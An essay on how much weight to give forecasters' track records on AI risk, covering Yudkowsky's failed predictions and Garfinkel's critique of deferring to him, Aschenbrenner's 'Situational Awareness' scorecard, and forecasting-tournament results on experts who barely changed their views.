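### Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about the dangers of AI than anyone else, and in 2022 he began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Many readers couldn't assess his reasons, so they had to decide how much his opinion alone should frighten them. That June, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) advised them to give it no more weight than the opinion of any other smart person who had studied the subject at length.

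Two of Garfinkel's six examples were predictions that had plainly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected people to destroy the world with it unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he thought his small team would build such an AI, probably by about 2008 or 2010.

The third example was a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a few programmers in a basement who have a deep insight and write a self-improving AI that changes the world very quickly. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's version would very likely prove wrong. The part about computing looks worse now than it did in 2022, since companies are on course to invest $650–700 billion in AI infrastructure this year, according to Matthews.

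Two more of Garfinkel's examples were about Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, the case for it still had large gaps. He had also relied on a mathematical argument about how rational agents behave, which several researchers later criticised. Garfinkel also trusted him less because, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but mainly because he had been slow to see that AI would be dangerous, rather than because he had been too sure of his dates.

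Garfinkel admitted he had cherry-picked the examples. Reflecting on the post later, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the first cases that came to mind. He said he should have either defended his advice about deference more fully or dropped it, and that he might remove the mathematical example.

Anyone who has written about the future for more than twenty years will have made some badly wrong predictions, and a critic who looks for them will find them. But Garfinkel originally chose these cases as the main beliefs guiding each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and anyone has only a few of those to choose from. He dropped that description because he wasn't sure he could defend it. If someone showed that it was right, the list would be much stronger evidence than he claimed.

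Garfinkel did stand by the nanotechnology example, which one critic had compared to a silly school essay. He replied that very few people aged about twenty conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also noted that the old prediction closely resembled the new one about AI. His reply is persuasive, although most people would want some allowance made for what they believed at that age.

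### Judging the person or the argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but argued that for someone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought deference was useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone by that standard, since many others had come to worry about AI.

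Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that this suits people whose job is to find new ideas. Someone with money to give away also needs the probabilities. Suppose a donor is considering work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, the work could still matter in half of all possible futures. If the chance is 99.99 per cent, it matters in one future in 10,000. (Shah had heard the higher figure second-hand and accepted that it might not be Yudkowsky's real estimate.)

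Ngo suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving his general view of the world substantial weight. A donor could, for example, divide her money among several thinkers and spend each share according to that thinker's priorities. Shah thought this was reasonable but pointed out that the donor would still have to choose the shares. Cutting Yudkowsky's share from 50 to 30 per cent would move a fifth of her money, and his record would be one of the few things she could use to decide.

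Ngo seems right about whom to read, and Garfinkel about whose numbers to adopt. Garfinkel wrote in his reflections that the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they are too easily convinced. Later converts have at least shown that they can change their minds.

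But Ngo also identified a flaw in using track records. People can look good on them by saying little or by quietly adopting the average of everyone else's opinions. Listeners who defer only to such people will be deferring to people who themselves defer to others. A list of old mistakes also goes out of date. Since Garfinkel wrote, Yudkowsky has apparently won his mathematics bet with Paul Christiano.

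### Have the AI people been right a lot?

Matthews reaches a much more favourable view of the wider community that Yudkowsky helped create. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He had expected to hear about malaria nets and was dismayed that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people was becoming preoccupied with speculation.

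Several of the people he met there later did important work in AI. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews now says that he trusts this community "much, much more". He attributes his error to assuming that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for AI if it were so important. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed.

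He has changed his mind only modestly. He used to dismiss this community's forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth, and he now responds to them with "extreme skepticism". A good record should have roughly this effect on a listener who still has sound reasons for doubt.

Matthews's evidence has weaknesses. He naturally remembers the people from 2015 who became influential, and influence isn't the same as accuracy, since Olah and Askell helped to build the technology whose importance they had foreseen. The same community also produced Yudkowsky's failed dates. Matthews calls Cotra's forecasts for 2025 "very, very accurate", but her own review of them was less favourable. He also discloses that he works for the organisation once called Open Philanthropy, which has funded research on AI risk. By the earlier reasoning, that is grounds for trusting him somewhat less, but not much less,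 because he had to concede a public mistake to make his case.

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing the years up to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". People tend to look up old essays by authors who have since become famous, so this one is probably better than a typical forecast from 2021. Its accuracy is still impressive and should raise trust in Kokotajlo's later forecasts, even though *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred.

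### Two years of "Situational Awareness"

Matthews also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose long essay "Situational Awareness" called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in June 2024. Matthews says most of the essay's predictions have turned out right, but a scorecard of eight major predictions, compiled two years after the essay, gives a more complicated picture.

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
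|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at their earlier pace | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his figures |
| Open models fade, leaving America with a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI arrives by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
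| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives somebody a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

"Most of them were right" is true only of the four predictions that already had a verdict, and two of the three correct ones concern AI's inputs rather than its outputs. Aschenbrenner's projection of $520 billion in AI investment for 2026 was too low, so he has earned some trust on spending, but not yet on the claims that would matter most. At the time, nobody had shown that AI could complete a research project unaided, which counted against AGI being close. Anthropic has since reported that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development, so the prediction that AGI is close looks stronger now than it did in the summer.

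Aschenbrenner's one clear miss was on geopolitics. He had argued that America could keep its lead by guarding its companies' secrets, but by mid-2026 Chinese developers were giving away models only three to six months behind the best American ones. One reader objected that the very best models were still private and that investors evidently valued them. The scorecard's compiler agreed that the verdict was closer than "wrong" suggests. The compiler also runs a website that tracks the predictions and benefits from attention to them, but published the reasons for each verdict so readers can check them. A listener could fairly trust Aschenbrenner more on data centres than on how quickly ideas spread between countries.

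### When only the date was wrong

A missed date always counts against the forecaster's confidence, but it may count very little against the underlying idea. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that today's methods can produce some new ability and, if they can, a 50 per cent chance that it will appear by the end of 2026. If it hasn't appeared by then, the chance that the methods can produce it falls to 67 per cent. If the listener had seen only a 10 per cent chance of it appearing that soon, the figure falls to 78 per cent. In either case, a forecaster who had said "certainly by 2026" would lose far more credibility than the idea would.

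This defence weakens with each missed deadline. If three such deadlines are missed, and each had an even chance of being met if the idea was right, the 80 per cent falls to 33. Supporters of an idea that keeps missing its deadlines should gradually lose faith in it, even if no single miss is decisive.

Risks are harder to test in this way. If a disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, ten years without one would still be about 90 per cent likely, so they would be little evidence about the risk. Yudkowsky's wrong date for nanotechnology is good evidence that he was overconfident in 1999, but it is hardly any evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, because that depends on how such systems behave and how well people can control them.

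A listener can also stop trusting a forecaster and still take the question seriously. Someone who dismissed Yudkowsky's estimates altogether would still have to consider what other researchers think, and many of them are seriously worried too. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages, which he called extremely high.

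### Experts who barely moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how Josh Rosenberg and six colleagues invited 22 people to try to settle their disagreement about AI risk by explaining their reasons to each other. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were specialists worried about AI. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours.

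At the beginning, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants said the discussions hadn't caused their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, since both put the chance by 2100 at about 90 per cent.

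The worried participants and the sceptics disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

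The much larger 2022 tournament had a similar result. Participants discussed their disagreements for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). AI may not be unusual in this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scientists who disagreed about other subjects ran joint studies, about 34 per cent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

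Superforecasters' doubts about AI deserve less deference than one reader of the 2023 study gave them. The reader argued that if a long, complicated argument can't persuade people chosen for their good predictions, it probably isn't good enough. That would be a strong point if the sceptics had earned their records in AI, but they hadn't, and superforecasters went on to do worse than specialists at predicting AI progress.

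The specialists haven't been proved right either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. People who correctly predicted AI test scores have earned more trust on that subject, but so far their accuracy is little evidence that they are right about extinction.

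Rosenberg's team also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Learning the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. A few more years of checked predictions will therefore probably not show listeners whom to believe about 2100.

### Other people's mistakes

A mistake by one side of an argument supports the other side only if one of them has to be right, though the other side usually treats it as a point in its favour. Zitron was wrong that AI had stopped improving in 2024, and Musk's dates for superhuman AI were also wrong. AI can improve quickly and still miss a particular deadline, or become very useful and still lose investors a lot of money.

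The Argument reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that people who reasoned from their feelings about AI did badly. Some disliked AI and concluded that it wouldn't affect the economy, while others liked technology and concluded that AI would smoothly make everyone richer.

In their 2008 debate about AI, Hanson and Yudkowsky were wrong about different things. Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data has held up better than Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team building a powerful AI in a basement. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, which Garfinkel considers a clear dead end. Someone who trusted Hanson about AI in general because Yudkowsky was wrong might have backed Cyc too.
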